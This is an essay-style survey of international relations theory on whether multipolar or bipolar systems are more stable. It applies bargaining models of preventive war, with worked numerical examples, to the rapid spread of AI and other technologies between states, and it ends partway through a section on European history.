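# Multipolarity and AI Competition: Are Several Powers More or Less Stable When Technology Spreads Fast?

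## Poles, stability and the spread of technology

Multipolarity is a distribution of power in which three or more states are strong enough that all others have to plan around them. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about whether such a world has more or fewer major wars than one with two leading powers. Advanced artificial intelligence has reopened the argument. Developers in one country can often reproduce within months what developers in another have built, but states differ widely in the money, computing power and skilled people they can devote to the copy. The argument is therefore now also about how quickly a lead disappears and whether a short lead makes war more or less likely.

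### Poles and how to count them

A *pole* is a state so strong that every other state must take it into account when planning its own security, and *polarity* is the number of poles in a system. A system with one pole is *unipolar*, one with two is *bipolar*, and one with three or more is *multipolar*. A multipolar system with exactly three poles is also called *tripolar*.

Which states count as poles is open to dispute. In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) counted a state as a pole if it had a reasonable prospect of defending itself against the leading state by its own efforts. During the Cold War, only the United States and the Soviet Union met that test. If both withdrew their forces from Central Europe, he expected the continent to have five major powers: Germany, France, Britain, perhaps Italy, and a Soviet Union that was no longer a superpower. His count was for Europe, and a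 worldwide count can differ because a distant state may be unable to bring its forces to a particular region.

The number of poles today depends on how power is measured. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel, Kornprobst and Paul, 2026) compares American and Chinese figures for 2024. The United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces, 37% of the world total, while China spent $314 billion, which looks like a world with one pole. Economic output was much closer, at $29.18 trillion for the United States and $18.75 trillion for China, and China has been ahead since 2017 after adjustment for local prices. That looks more like two poles. The essay predicts a "contested bipolarity" lasting perhaps two decades, until India, Brazil and Indonesia close some of the gap. Projections to 2050 deserve some caution, but the near-term part of the forecast depends only on the figures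 above.

### Stability, diffusion, and offence against defence

The word *stability* is confusing because scholars have used it to mean different things. Mearsheimer meant the absence of wars and major crises. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines it more broadly as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, with no single nation dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. Lewis Fry Richardson, who built mathematical models of arms races, meant only that a system returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance. In this sense, an arms race can be stable if everyone's spending rises in step.

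For questions of war and peace, it helps to distinguish *stability*, a low probability of war between major powers, from *durability*, how long a distribution of power lasts. A system can have either without the other. The two poles of the bipolar world after 1945 never went to war with each other, but the system ended within half a century, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Europe's multipolar system lasted until 1945, even though there was a war somewhere in it for much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

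*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology, and of the ability to use it, from the state that first has it to others. A government may be able to buy a weapon or download software but still lack *adoption capacity*, meaning the money, skills and organisation that turn an available technology into usable power.

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether existing technology and doctrine make attacking easier or harder than defending. Mearsheimer reasoned that when defence has the advantage, aggressors expect to fail and other states have less need to expand for security. Mearsheimer thought the idea applied to nuclear weapons but not conventional ones, whereas work by He and colleagues applies it to both. Leaders' beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Before the First World War, many leaders thought the new weapons favoured whoever struck first, although the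 defender actually had the advantage.

### Why the number of powers and the speed of copying are separate

The number of poles and the speed at which technology spreads can change independently. Suppose one of two great powers invents a new weapon. If the other copies it in six months, there are still two poles. If copying takes ten years, there are probably still two, but tensions are much higher in the meantime. The number of poles can also change without any technology spreading, as when a great power breaks up or several small states unite.

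Polarity and the spread of technology affect each other over time. A state that keeps copying the leader's technology, and has the capacity to adopt it, may eventually become a pole, while a pole that keeps failing to copy may lose that status. But being a pole also takes people, industry and territory, which copying cannot supply. Waltz (2000) likewise distinguished changes in weaponry from changes in polarity. In his view, both had large effects throughout the international system, but neither transformed international politics.

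Confusing the number of major powers with the spread of technology leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who sees a technology spreading fast may conclude that the world is multipolar, even if most of the states that have the technology can do little with it. Someone who sees two dominant powers may expect the calm of the late Cold War, overlooking that nuclear weapons spread slowly.

### The case for two poles

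Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist and the leading figure of the neorealist school, made the case for two poles in a 1964 article, *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, and built it into a general theory in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. He began from anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states to protect one from another. Each state has to protect itself, and the steps it takes, such as arming or recruiting allies, leave others feeling less safe. He argued that war therefore recurs whatever the character of the states, and that its frequency depends partly on the number of great powers.

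Part of the advantage of having only two great powers is that fewer pairs of them can go to war. Two great powers form one pair, while five form ten. Mearsheimer extended this argument to small states. In a bipolar world the great powers demand allegiance, so most small states belong to one bloc or the other and have little opportunity to fight each other. They also have little opportunity to run their own affairs, which is a real disadvantage for them. When there are several great powers, small states can stay outside the blocs, and a war between two of them can draw in the great powers.

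Waltz also argued that miscalculation is more likely among several great powers than between two. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, a restatement of his argument from late in the Cold War, he noted that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, could describe the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938 as a quarrel among faraway people of whom the British knew nothing. Harry Truman could not say that about Korea in 1950, because with only two great powers, anything that affected the fortunes of one concerned the other, and no third power could deal with it instead. A would-be aggressor therefore knew who would resist, whereas the German leaders before both world wars faced several possible opponents and could hope that these would not unite.

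Mearsheimer distinguished two mistakes that states are more likely to make in a world of several powers. First, a state may misjudge how firmly an opponent will stand on an issue. Two long-term rivals gradually learn each other's limits, but when partners and enemies keep changing, states must work out the rules again each time. Second, a state may misjudge the coalition it will face, either by overlooking some of its members or by counting on allies who then don't help. This second mistake is almost impossible with only two poles, because each side has one main enemy and knows which one it is.

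The remaining argument is about how states *balance*, that is, gather enough strength to deter a stronger rival. They can use their own money, factories and soldiers, or they can rely on allies. Allies are cheaper and quicker to get but less reliable. Mearsheimer noted that partners may try to shift the burden to each other, stay out in the hope that two rivals will wear each other down, or not believe they will be targets until the aggressor has already won something. Even willing partners need time to negotiate, and an aggressor may move before they finish. Geography can also get in the way if buffer states separate the aggressor from those who would threaten it. In a bipolar world, the second power has no ally large enough to make up the difference, so it must build up its own strength, which it also controls.

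A superpower can also control its allies. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, they tried to present the United States with a fait accompli. The United States dissociated itself from the attack and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. Waltz pointed out that it could do this because its security did not depend on either ally. Germany could not treat Austria-Hungary this way in 1914 because it depended on Austria-Hungary for its security.

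Waltz admitted that two rival powers tend to overreact, because each treats any loss as the other's gain and responds to everything. He preferred this to miscalculation among several powers because, at worst, overreaction wastes money on unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. But the wars in Korea and Vietnam devastated both countries, so his case for two poles holds only if stability means the absence of war between the major powers themselves.

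Mearsheimer's case that two poles are more stable than several rests chiefly on deduction, as he said himself. He compared some 50 million European dead in the two world wars with probably no more than 15,000 in European conflicts from 1945 to 1990, but bipolarity was only one of the things that had changed. The two poles were also roughly equal in military strength, and both had nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer said that he could not state the relative importance of the three factors, and Waltz found it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone explained the peace. Mearsheimer also conceded that no study had conclusively compared the two kinds of system, because Europe had been multipolar until 1945 and the ancient pairs (Athens and Sparta, Rome and Carthage) are too poorly documented. In 1990 the argument was plausible but had little evidence beyond the Cold War. Scholars have since run statistical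 tests over longer periods.

### Equal and unequal poles

Counting poles leaves out their relative strength. Mearsheimer argued that both bipolar and multipolar systems are safer when the poles are close to equal, and that the most important ratio is between the leading state and its nearest competitor. In his reading, most of Europe's general wars began when one state grew strong enough to hope to defeat the others one at a time. He named Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and Germany under Wilhelm II and under Hitler. Europe's two long periods without a major war, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914, fell mostly in years when no state was that strong.

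John Mearsheimer's 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* distinguishes two kinds of multipolarity. Both have several great powers, but only *unbalanced multipolarity*
 includes a potential hegemon, a state with a realistic chance of dominating the rest, while *balanced multipolarity* has none. Mearsheimer ranked bipolarity as the most peaceful arrangement, followed by balanced multipolarity, with unbalanced multipolarity by far the most dangerous.

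Having several powers also tends to preserve the inequality between them, because the second-strongest state can look for allies instead of building up its own strength, as a lone rival would have to. Mearsheimer noted a related problem with having three powers: if two combine against the third, it has no one left to turn to.

### The case for several poles

Karl Deutsch of Yale and J. David Singer of Michigan published the opposite argument in the same year as Waltz's article. They argued that wars should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two poles towards several, and presented this as a formal version of what writers on the balance of power had long believed.

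They started from the same pairs of states that Waltz counted against multipolarity, but interpreted them differently. Any two states can fight, but they can also trade, bargain or side together against another state. With many pairs, interests cut across each other. Two states that quarrel over a border may need each other in a dispute with a third, or may share a partner neither wants to lose, so no single conflict divides all states into two sides. In a tight bipolar system, where nearly every state belongs to one of two blocs, these crossing ties are scarce, and each new dispute adds to the existing division.

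Deutsch and Singer's other argument was that governments have limited attention for the outside world. Moving towards war with another state takes a good deal of it, because leaders have to follow the rival closely, mobilise against it and answer its moves. Deutsch and Singer assumed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it behaves in ways that tend towards armed conflict. The more independent powers there are, the smaller the share available for each, and the fewer quarrels receive that minimum.

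Waltz would have seen the same scattered attention as a danger, because he argued that in a multipolar world threats go unwatched and responsibility for meeting them is unclear. Both effects are probably real. A distracted government is slower to escalate a quarrel but also slower to deter an aggressor, so which effect dominates depends on how most major wars start. Distraction makes war less likely if most grow out of two states provoking each other, but more likely if most begin, as Mearsheimer thought, with an ambitious state testing whether anyone will stop it.

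Deutsch and Singer's model showed that a system of several powers playing by balance-of-power rules destroys itself in the long run, because powers drop out and new ones do not replace them fast enough. For historical data, they pointed to the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They still judged tight bipolar systems to be substantially less stable in both the short and the long run, so the result qualifies their case for several poles without reversing it.

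### The claim that one dominant power is safest

Some scholars reject both positions and hold that a single dominant state keeps the peace best. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), described international order as something a leading power sets up and enforces. While its lead is clear, other states know what it will tolerate. Major war becomes likely when a challenger grows faster, because the distribution of territory, influence and prestige then no longer matches the distribution of strength. William Wohlforth applied similar reasoning to the United States in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that American power was so far ahead that no state could bid for leadership or assemble a coalition strong enough to balance it, which removed the two usual causes of great-power war. Waltz, by contrast, argued that excessive strength prompts other states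 to arm and to combine against whoever has it. Mearsheimer thought a true hegemon would be very secure, but that states almost never become one, and that none had done so in Europe since its state system arose in the seventeenth century. Even if dominance keeps the peace, the periods when a state is gaining or losing it may be dangerous.

### The arithmetic of pairs

Each of *n* powers can fight any of the other *n* − 1. The product *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could fight. Two powers make 1 pair, three make 3, five make 10 and eight make 28.

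If each pair of powers has a 1% chance of going to war in a given year, independently of the other pairs, the chance of at least one war that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of pairs. The 1% is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. At that rate, the yearly chance of war is about 1% with two powers, 3% with three, 10% with five and 25% with eight. Over ten years, it is about 10% with two powers and 63% with five.

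The result depends entirely on each pair's risk of war staying at 1% as *n* grows, an assumption that conflicts with Deutsch and Singer's attention argument. A power that divides its attention evenly gives each rival 100% of it when there are two powers, 50% when there are three, 25% when there are five and about 14% when there are eight. If the risk within a pair shrinks in proportion to that share, each pair among five powers has a 0.25% chance of war instead of 1%. If a quarrel escalates only when both governments are attending to it, the two shares multiply, and the risk per pair drops to about 0.06%.

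| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Yearly chance of a war: risk per pair fixed at 1% | Risk shrinks with one side's attention | Risk shrinks with both sides' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 25% | 3.9% | 0.6% |

So attention can reduce or reverse the effect of having more powers, depending on how strongly it matters. More powers make the system safer only if the risk per pair falls faster than the number of pairs rises. Going from two powers to five raises the number of pairs from one to ten, so the risk per pair has to fall below a tenth of its old value.

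In the middle case, where risk shrinks with one side's attention, a single state's yearly chance of being in a war stays at about 1% however many powers there are, because as powers are added it has more rivals but each is less dangerous to it. Deutsch and Singer distinguished the standpoint of the system from that of the individual nation, and the two differ here because adding powers increases the number of wars in the system without raising any one state's risk.

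A strict minimum of the kind they described would have a more abrupt effect. If war needed at least 20% of a government's attention, evenly divided attention would rule it out once there were more than six powers. But governments pay more attention to the strongest state, the nearest, or the one that last attacked them. In an unbalanced multipolar system they mostly watch the potential hegemon, and its rivalry with each of them may be nearly as intense as a bipolar one. The attention argument is therefore strongest for balanced multipolarity and weakest for the unbalanced kind, which Mearsheimer feared most.

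The assumption that pairs of states go to war independently is also doubtful, because alliances pull states into each other's wars, so wars come in clusters. For the same average risk per pair, clustering lowers the chance of any war in a given year but raises the number of powers that fight when war breaks out. A count of pairs also understates how hard it is to predict coalitions. If none stay neutral, three powers can split into two opposing camps in 3 ways, five in 15 and eight in 127. These numbers grow much faster than the number of pairs, which gives some support to Waltz's point that the strength of coalitions is hard to estimate.

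### What fast diffusion could change

Scholars on both sides of the debate over multipolarity judged an increase in the number of poles differently from the spread of weapons. In the 1960s, Deutsch and Singer welcomed a move towards more poles, provided the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed or controlled. Mearsheimer feared a Europe with more poles, but recommended that Germany acquire a secure nuclear deterrent and that the spread stop there. Neither side was considering a technology that rivals copy in months.

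Fast copying changes the number of pairs of powers only if it produces new poles. Going from two powers to five, for example, raises the number of pairs from one to ten. But if the capacity to adopt a technology stays concentrated in two countries, the technology can spread nearly everywhere without creating new poles.

The rapid spread of technology seems to make miscalculation more likely, because rivals' estimates of each other's strength go out of date quickly. In a system of five powers, each has to track four rivals and their possible coalitions, rather than the single rival it would have in a system of two. Mearsheimer observed that weapons which make relative power easier to judge discourage unwarranted optimism. A technology that spreads invisibly, as software can, makes relative power harder to judge and so leaves more room for such optimism. But a state that knows its rivals will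 soon have the same capabilities can estimate their strength from its own, which partly offsets the problem.

The argument about balancing changes more. Bipolarity's advantage was that it forced states to rely on their own efforts, whereas a state in a multipolar system is tempted to rely on allies because that takes little effort or time. But a state that copies the leader's technology is also relying on its own efforts. If copying becomes as easy and quick as forming an alliance, a state in a multipolar system has less reason to leave balancing to others, and the gap between the leader and the next state tends to close. Fast diffusion could therefore push an unbalanced multipolar system towards a balanced one, but this depends on which states can use the technology. If only the leader's closest rival can, those two pull ahead of the rest and the system drifts towards bipolarity.

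Deutsch and Singer's argument is harder to apply to fast-spreading technology, because a note to their article excludes radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. Their point about ties between states may survive such changes, but their point about the minimum attention that a conflict requires might not. A technology that let a government watch and threaten many rivals at once, with little effort by its officials, would lower that minimum and so reduce the protection a state gets from being one of seven rivals.

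If peace depends on a single dominant power, as Gilpin argued, the fast spread of technology is almost entirely bad for stability. Gilpin counted the spread of a dominant state's techniques to other states among the causes of that state's decline. When rivals can copy a lead within months, no state has the long, undisputed superiority that such a peace requires.

T. V. Paul and his co-authors draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. They write that a foolproof offensive capability in the hands of one great power or coalition could upset today's restraint, but they think this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread so rapidly. Without such a monopoly, nuclear deterrence and defence-friendly conventional weapons keep rivalry at a low level of violence, pursued through tariffs, export controls, contests over institutions and proxy wars on the periphery. The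 growing freedom of middle-sized states to avoid taking sides also helps. They count on bipolarity between the United States and China as a buffer and expect coordination problems in a multipolar future, so their argument is not a case for many poles. They also allow that cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons may lower the threshold for limited nuclear use, and that AI could shift power towards companies and other non-state actors.

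The hopeful view depends on rapid diffusion, but the essay does not measure how rapid it is, and one of its own examples of the rivalry, American restrictions on China's access to advanced semiconductors, is an attempt to slow it down. A weapon can also remain dangerous when no state has a monopoly on it. Waltz's confidence in nuclear deterrence depended on no state being able to disarm another with a first strike. If the technology that spreads favours attack, two states could each gain by striking first, where before only one could. Even a state that is certain to lose its lead may be tempted to use it while it lasts, and a state that is catching up cannot easily promise to show restraint once it has caught up.

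## Why a fast shift in power can lead to war

Wars destroy lives and money, and often damage what the two sides are fighting over. Two governments that could foresee the result of a war would both do better to agree to that result in advance and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) treated their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war, and he thought most standard explanations left it unsolved. Waltz's point that no authority stands above states explains why they are able to fight, but not why they fail to find a settlement that both would prefer.

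### The bargain that usually exists

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war for it, and fighting would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. On average, war brings the stronger state 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the weaker one 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

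If the stronger state's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range of acceptable divisions moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays just as wide. Relative strength determines how much each state gets, not whether a bargain exists, so inequality between two states is not in itself a reason for them to fight.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach the bargain. One is that each side knows its strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reason to hide or exaggerate them. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance. Japan could not correct the Russian view because Russia had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining Japan's war plan might have ruined it.

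The other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain exists but at least one side will have an incentive to break it later, and nobody can enforce it. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argued that commitment problems explain wars that missing information does not. As Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, it became less willing to accommodate him. If uncertainty had been the obstacle, better knowledge should have made a settlement easier.

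Fearon also accepted that some prizes might be impossible to divide, though he doubted that this mattered much in practice. Powell replied that two states could always draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds of winning as in a war and none of the destruction. They don't do so because the loser of the draw would not hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem.

### The condition for war

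A shift in power creates a commitment problem because the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger. It would promise today to keep accepting its present share, since that would prevent an attack while it is weak. But both sides know it will have no reason to keep the promise later.

In Fearon's formal model, two states share a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. Both value a gain in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same gain today, so the whole stream is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*). The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and a lower probability *p*₂ from the next period on. The winner keeps the prize forever, and war causes the declining state a one-time loss of *c*.

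1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect *p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*.
2. If it waits, a war in the next period would bring it only *p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The rising state will then offer just enough to match that figure, because it needs to offer no more.
3. The most the rising state can concede today is the whole prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*[*p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*] to the declining state.
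4. The declining state fights if the amount in step 1 is larger than the amount in step 3. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and collecting terms gives the condition *p*₁ − *dp*₂ > (1 − *d*)(1 + (1 − *d*)*c*).

Fearon wrote the condition with the rising state's chances of winning instead, but the two versions are equivalent.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10, and *c* is 1. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.60 to 0.30 in one step, the left-hand side is 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33, which is larger, so the state fights. War now is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to it, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.8, even if its rival hands over everything today.

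In this account, both sides agree about the odds of winning, and neither is bent on conquest. Fearon stressed that the declining state may fight without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders' fear of Russia before 1914 was partly of this kind. The political scientist Jack Levy adds that the rising state need not overtake its rival, since even a limited shift weakens the stronger side's bargaining position.

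### One large step or several small ones

The same fall from 0.60 to 0.30 can pass peacefully if it takes six steps of 0.05. On the first step the left-hand side is 0.60 − 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.105, just under the threshold, and it declines to 0.08 by the sixth. At each step the rising state is still weak enough, and can concede enough, to make waiting worthwhile for its rival. But the concessions are large. To keep the peace, the rising state has to leave its rival 95% of the prize in the first period and 70% in the sixth, before cutting the share to 20% for good.

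Powell showed that a similar comparison underlies several kinds of conflict, including civil wars and coups. Bargaining breaks down when the rising side's gain in power within one period exceeds the surplus from avoiding a fight, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could win by force. The condition also covers pre-emptive war. A state that keeps negotiating when it could strike first gives its opponent the chance to strike instead, which worsens its own odds. Fearon calculated that no peaceful division is safe from attack if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. He doubted that this had ever caused a war by itself, because European leaders in July 1914 had already lived at peace with the same weapons.

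Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Fearon later found that two states can trade land for peace indefinitely if each transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. War requires a transfer that changes those odds sharply, as when control of one mountain pass changes who would win.

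A slow shift can still lead to war. In the six-step example, raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the threshold to 0.0525, below the 0.0775 from the first step, so the declining state fights. Patient governments care more about future losses, and a one-off cost of 1 matters less when the prize is worth 20 in total.

Powell preferred to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, so that it stays costly however patient the states are. Even then, a slow decline can lead to war. Suppose *d* is 0.99, so that the prize is worth 100 in total, and war destroys a tenth of it. The declining state has a 0.60 chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.60 × 90 = 54 to it. If it looks only one step ahead, when its chance will be 0.55, peace could still be worth as much as 59.9. But after six steps the rising state could secure 63 by force, so it would leave the declining state at most 37. Even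 if the declining state received the whole prize in each of the six periods before that, peace would be worth at most 40.7 to it today. It therefore fights at once because of the total decline it expects, although no single step would be enough to make it fight.

Krainin (2015) showed more generally that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, though the war may come only after a delay. This result brings the bargaining model closer to older theories about the long rise and decline of great powers. It also means that no fixed number of months or years makes a shift "fast", because speed matters only relative to how far ahead governments look and how much they expect a war to cost.

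### What fast copying does to the leader

A state can catch up by copying a technology. Suppose a leader would win a war with probability 0.70 today because it has a technology that its rival lacks. Once the rival has copied the technology and learned to use it, the odds are even. The table applies the condition to this case and to the earlier one, again with *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 1.

| Fall in the chance of winning | *p*₁ − *dp*₂ on the first step (war if above 0.11) | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
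|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.30 in one step | 0.33 | 5 | 2.8 | War |
| 0.60 to 0.30 in six steps | 0.105 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 0.70 to 0.50 in one step | 0.25 | 6 | 4.6 | War |
| 0.70 to 0.50 in five steps | 0.106 | 6 | 6.04 | Peace |

A stronger leader accepts a smaller drop in its chance of winning before it fights, because it has more to lose by waiting. With these numbers, a state with a 0.60 chance of winning accepts a drop of about 0.055 per period, one at 0.70 accepts 0.044, and one at 0.90 accepts only 0.022. A leader at 0.70 will fight even if its rival has only about a 22% chance of drawing level in the next period.

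The delay between obtaining a technology and being able to use it gives the leading state an opportunity to attack. *Putin's Preventive War*, an article on the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, lists Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 among preventive wars. Egypt had received a large new supply of arms, and Israel wanted to act before Egyptian forces mastered them. Low adoption capacity can therefore put a state in danger for a time, if others can see what it has acquired and expect it to learn to use it.

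A leading state might try to stay ahead by spending more, but Powell described a separate route to war in which a state can deter its rival indefinitely but finds that doing so costs more than trying to remove the threat. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, Eisenhower worried that the expense of matching the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Fast copying would increase that expense because each advance would provide a shorter lead.

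### What fast copying does to the leader's rivals

Fast copying also reduces the risk of war, because rivals have less to fear from a lead they can soon copy. Before a breakthrough, only the state that expects to fall behind has a motive for preventive war. Suppose two equal states each have a 0.50 chance of winning, and one is about to gain an advantage that will cut the other's chance to 0.30. For the state about to fall behind, war now is worth 4, which is an expected gain of 5 minus war losses of 1. If the new lead is permanent, peace is worth at most 2.8, so that state attacks.

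Now suppose the rival can copy the advantage after one period and return to even odds, which are again worth 4 to it. Even if it gets nothing while it is behind, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24, so it has no reason to attack. If copying takes two periods, the figure falls to 3.92 and it attacks. The speed of copying can therefore determine whether a rival attacks to stop a breakthrough.

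This reassurance is weaker if the leader may use its advantage before it disappears. Once ahead, it is in the same position as the leader in the table whose odds are about to fall from 0.70 to 0.50. If the rival expects to be attacked at that point, waiting is worth only 2.8 to it, the same as if the lead were permanent, so it strikes before the breakthrough. Fast copying reassures the rival only if something else restrains the leader, such as a war too damaging to start or good terms that it expects to keep after the rival catches up.

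Very fast copying may remove the problem by preventing large leads from forming. If a rival copies each small improvement before the next one arrives, the odds never reach 0.70. A technology is dangerous when it first gives its owner a large advantage and then spreads abruptly. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's model to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before one state builds it. The risk should be greatest if rivals expect the winner's lead to last, and smaller if they expect to copy the technology quickly and to be safe in the meantime.

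### Wars that settle nothing

The model assumes that the winner keeps the prize for ever, but many attacks, including strikes on nuclear programmes, can only delay a rival. In the first example, the declining state gets half the prize per period at odds of 0.60 and a fifth at odds of 0.30, so each period of delay saves it 0.3 of the prize. If a strike cost as much as the war did, it would have to delay the rival by eight periods to be worth more than the concessions the rival could offer today. If it cost a tenth as much, three periods would be enough. A strike causes less delay when the target can rebuild quickly by copying others. Fast diffusion therefore gives a leader a stronger motive to attack but makes an attack less effective, unless the leader can win outright.

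*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) makes a related argument about military strategy, based on twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. Lee argues that war is likely when the declining state has a strategy of manoeuvre, which promises a quick victory through movement and surprise. If the state has only a strategy of attrition, which wears the enemy down over time, he expects the shift to pass peacefully. This fits the model, since a long war is more destructive and settles less. However, twelve cases are a small sample, and a government may choose a strategy of manoeuvre because it wants a war.

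### Arming in secret

The basic model also assumes that power shifts without a government choosing it, as it might through economic growth. But a government chooses to start a weapons programme, and a rival that sees the programme can threaten to attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found that if both sides can observe arming perfectly, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter a state from arming, so neither the shift nor the war occurs. War becomes possible when a state may be arming in secret.

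In the earlier example, the weaker state has a 0.40 chance of winning a war and gets half the prize each period, which is worth 5 in total. If it openly starts a programme that would raise its chance to 0.70, it provokes a war worth only 3 to it (4 in expected winnings minus 1 lost in the fighting), so it does better not to start. If it can finish the programme in secret, it gets 7.7 in total, before the cost of the weapons. Its rival knows this and has to act on suspicion. Once the rival thinks there is a 19% chance of a secret programme, it prefers war even if the weaker state concedes the whole of today's prize.

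A war that starts this way may be a mistake. Debs and Monteiro applied their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to remove weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The weaker state would often like to prove that it isn't building such weapons, but doing so can mean exposing its defences to the enemy. The risk of war therefore depends on how visible the copying of technology is, as well as how fast it happens. Because software can spread unseen, a state may be surprised by a real shift in power or attack over an imaginary one.

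Fearon noted that a rising state might reduce the danger by transferring or limiting the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains. This works only if the others can verify the transfer and the state cannot reverse it. Land meets both requirements reasonably well, but knowledge does not, because a state that shares what it knows still has it. Sharing can at least bring the two sides level.

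### More than two states

With three or more states, the declining state has to consider what the others will do. Fearon argued that multipolarity can explain a war between rational states only if it creates an information problem or a commitment problem. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) extended the bargaining model to any number of countries whose military strength varies randomly over time. But the two-state condition is enough to show that other states can make war more or less likely.

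In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.30 in one step. A third state can prevent the war by defending the rising state today, if its help reduces the declining state's present chance of winning to 0.38 or less. It can also prevent the war by promising to protect the declining state later, if that keeps the declining state's future chance of winning at about 0.545 or more. If the third state instead joins the attack and raises the present chance to 0.70, the left-hand side of the condition rises from 0.33 to 0.43 and the motive for war is stronger.

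An ally's promise to protect a declining state has the same weakness as the rising state's promise, because the ally may prefer to side with the stronger power when the time comes. Realignment can also cause a sudden shift in power. Economic growth usually takes decades to change the balance of power much, but a great power can change it in a day by switching sides. Multipolar systems therefore have a source of fast shifts that a world of two powers lacks, even when no technology is spreading.

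However, a declining state gains less from attacking one rival when it has several. If it defeats a rival that is copying its technology, others may still catch up, and the war will have left it weaker when they do. Threatened states are also tempted to let others fight a preventive war, just as they are tempted to leave balancing to others.

Historical evidence gives some support to the idea that alliances matter. In *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, Kim (1992) studied great-power conflicts from 1648 to 1815 using an index of army size, population and sea power, adjusted for the support each side could expect from allies. He found that war was most likely when a challenger and its allies caught up with the dominant state. The estimated probability of war was about 34 percentage points higher at complete equality than for the most unequal pairs in his data.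 However, this finding concerns how equal the two sides were, and only indirectly how fast they became equal. Kim also counted several pairs of states from the same war as separate cases, and warned that this made his significance tests only a rough guide.

States have often accepted decline without fighting. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that democracies facing a rising challenger had chosen accommodation, defensive alliances or rearmament, and that none had started a preventive war. The claim can hold at most for contests over leadership among great powers, since Israel, a democracy, started a preventive war against Egypt in 1956. But it suggests that domestic politics matters, which the model leaves out by treating each state as a single decision-maker. Powell showed that a government may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help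 it stay in power. The same shift in power can therefore end differently depending on who governs the declining state and what they personally stand to lose.

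## What past centuries show about the number of powers and war

Waltz argued that two competing powers are more stable than several. He compared the years before each world war, when several powers competed, with the Cold War, when only two did. Those periods also differ in many other ways. A fairer test would be a period when the number of powers changed while weapons, governments and disputes stayed roughly the same.

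### Europe from 1495 to 1559

Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, classed Europe as multipolar from 1495 and bipolar from 1521 to 1559. By 1521 Charles V ruled Spain, the Low Countries, southern Italy and the Austrian lands, so several states that had once acted separately now formed one very large power. His main opponents were the Ottoman Empire and France. Hopf drew partly on Levy's catalogue of great-power wars, which also starts in 1495.

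Hopf found that war hardly declined after 1521, although it should have declined clearly if two poles make for peace. To explain this, he looked for a cause that had also stayed constant, and argued that it was the offence-defence balance. He defined this balance broadly, to include the technical military balance, leaders' strategic beliefs, and the *cumulativity* of power resources, meaning how far conquered land and people add to the conqueror's strength.

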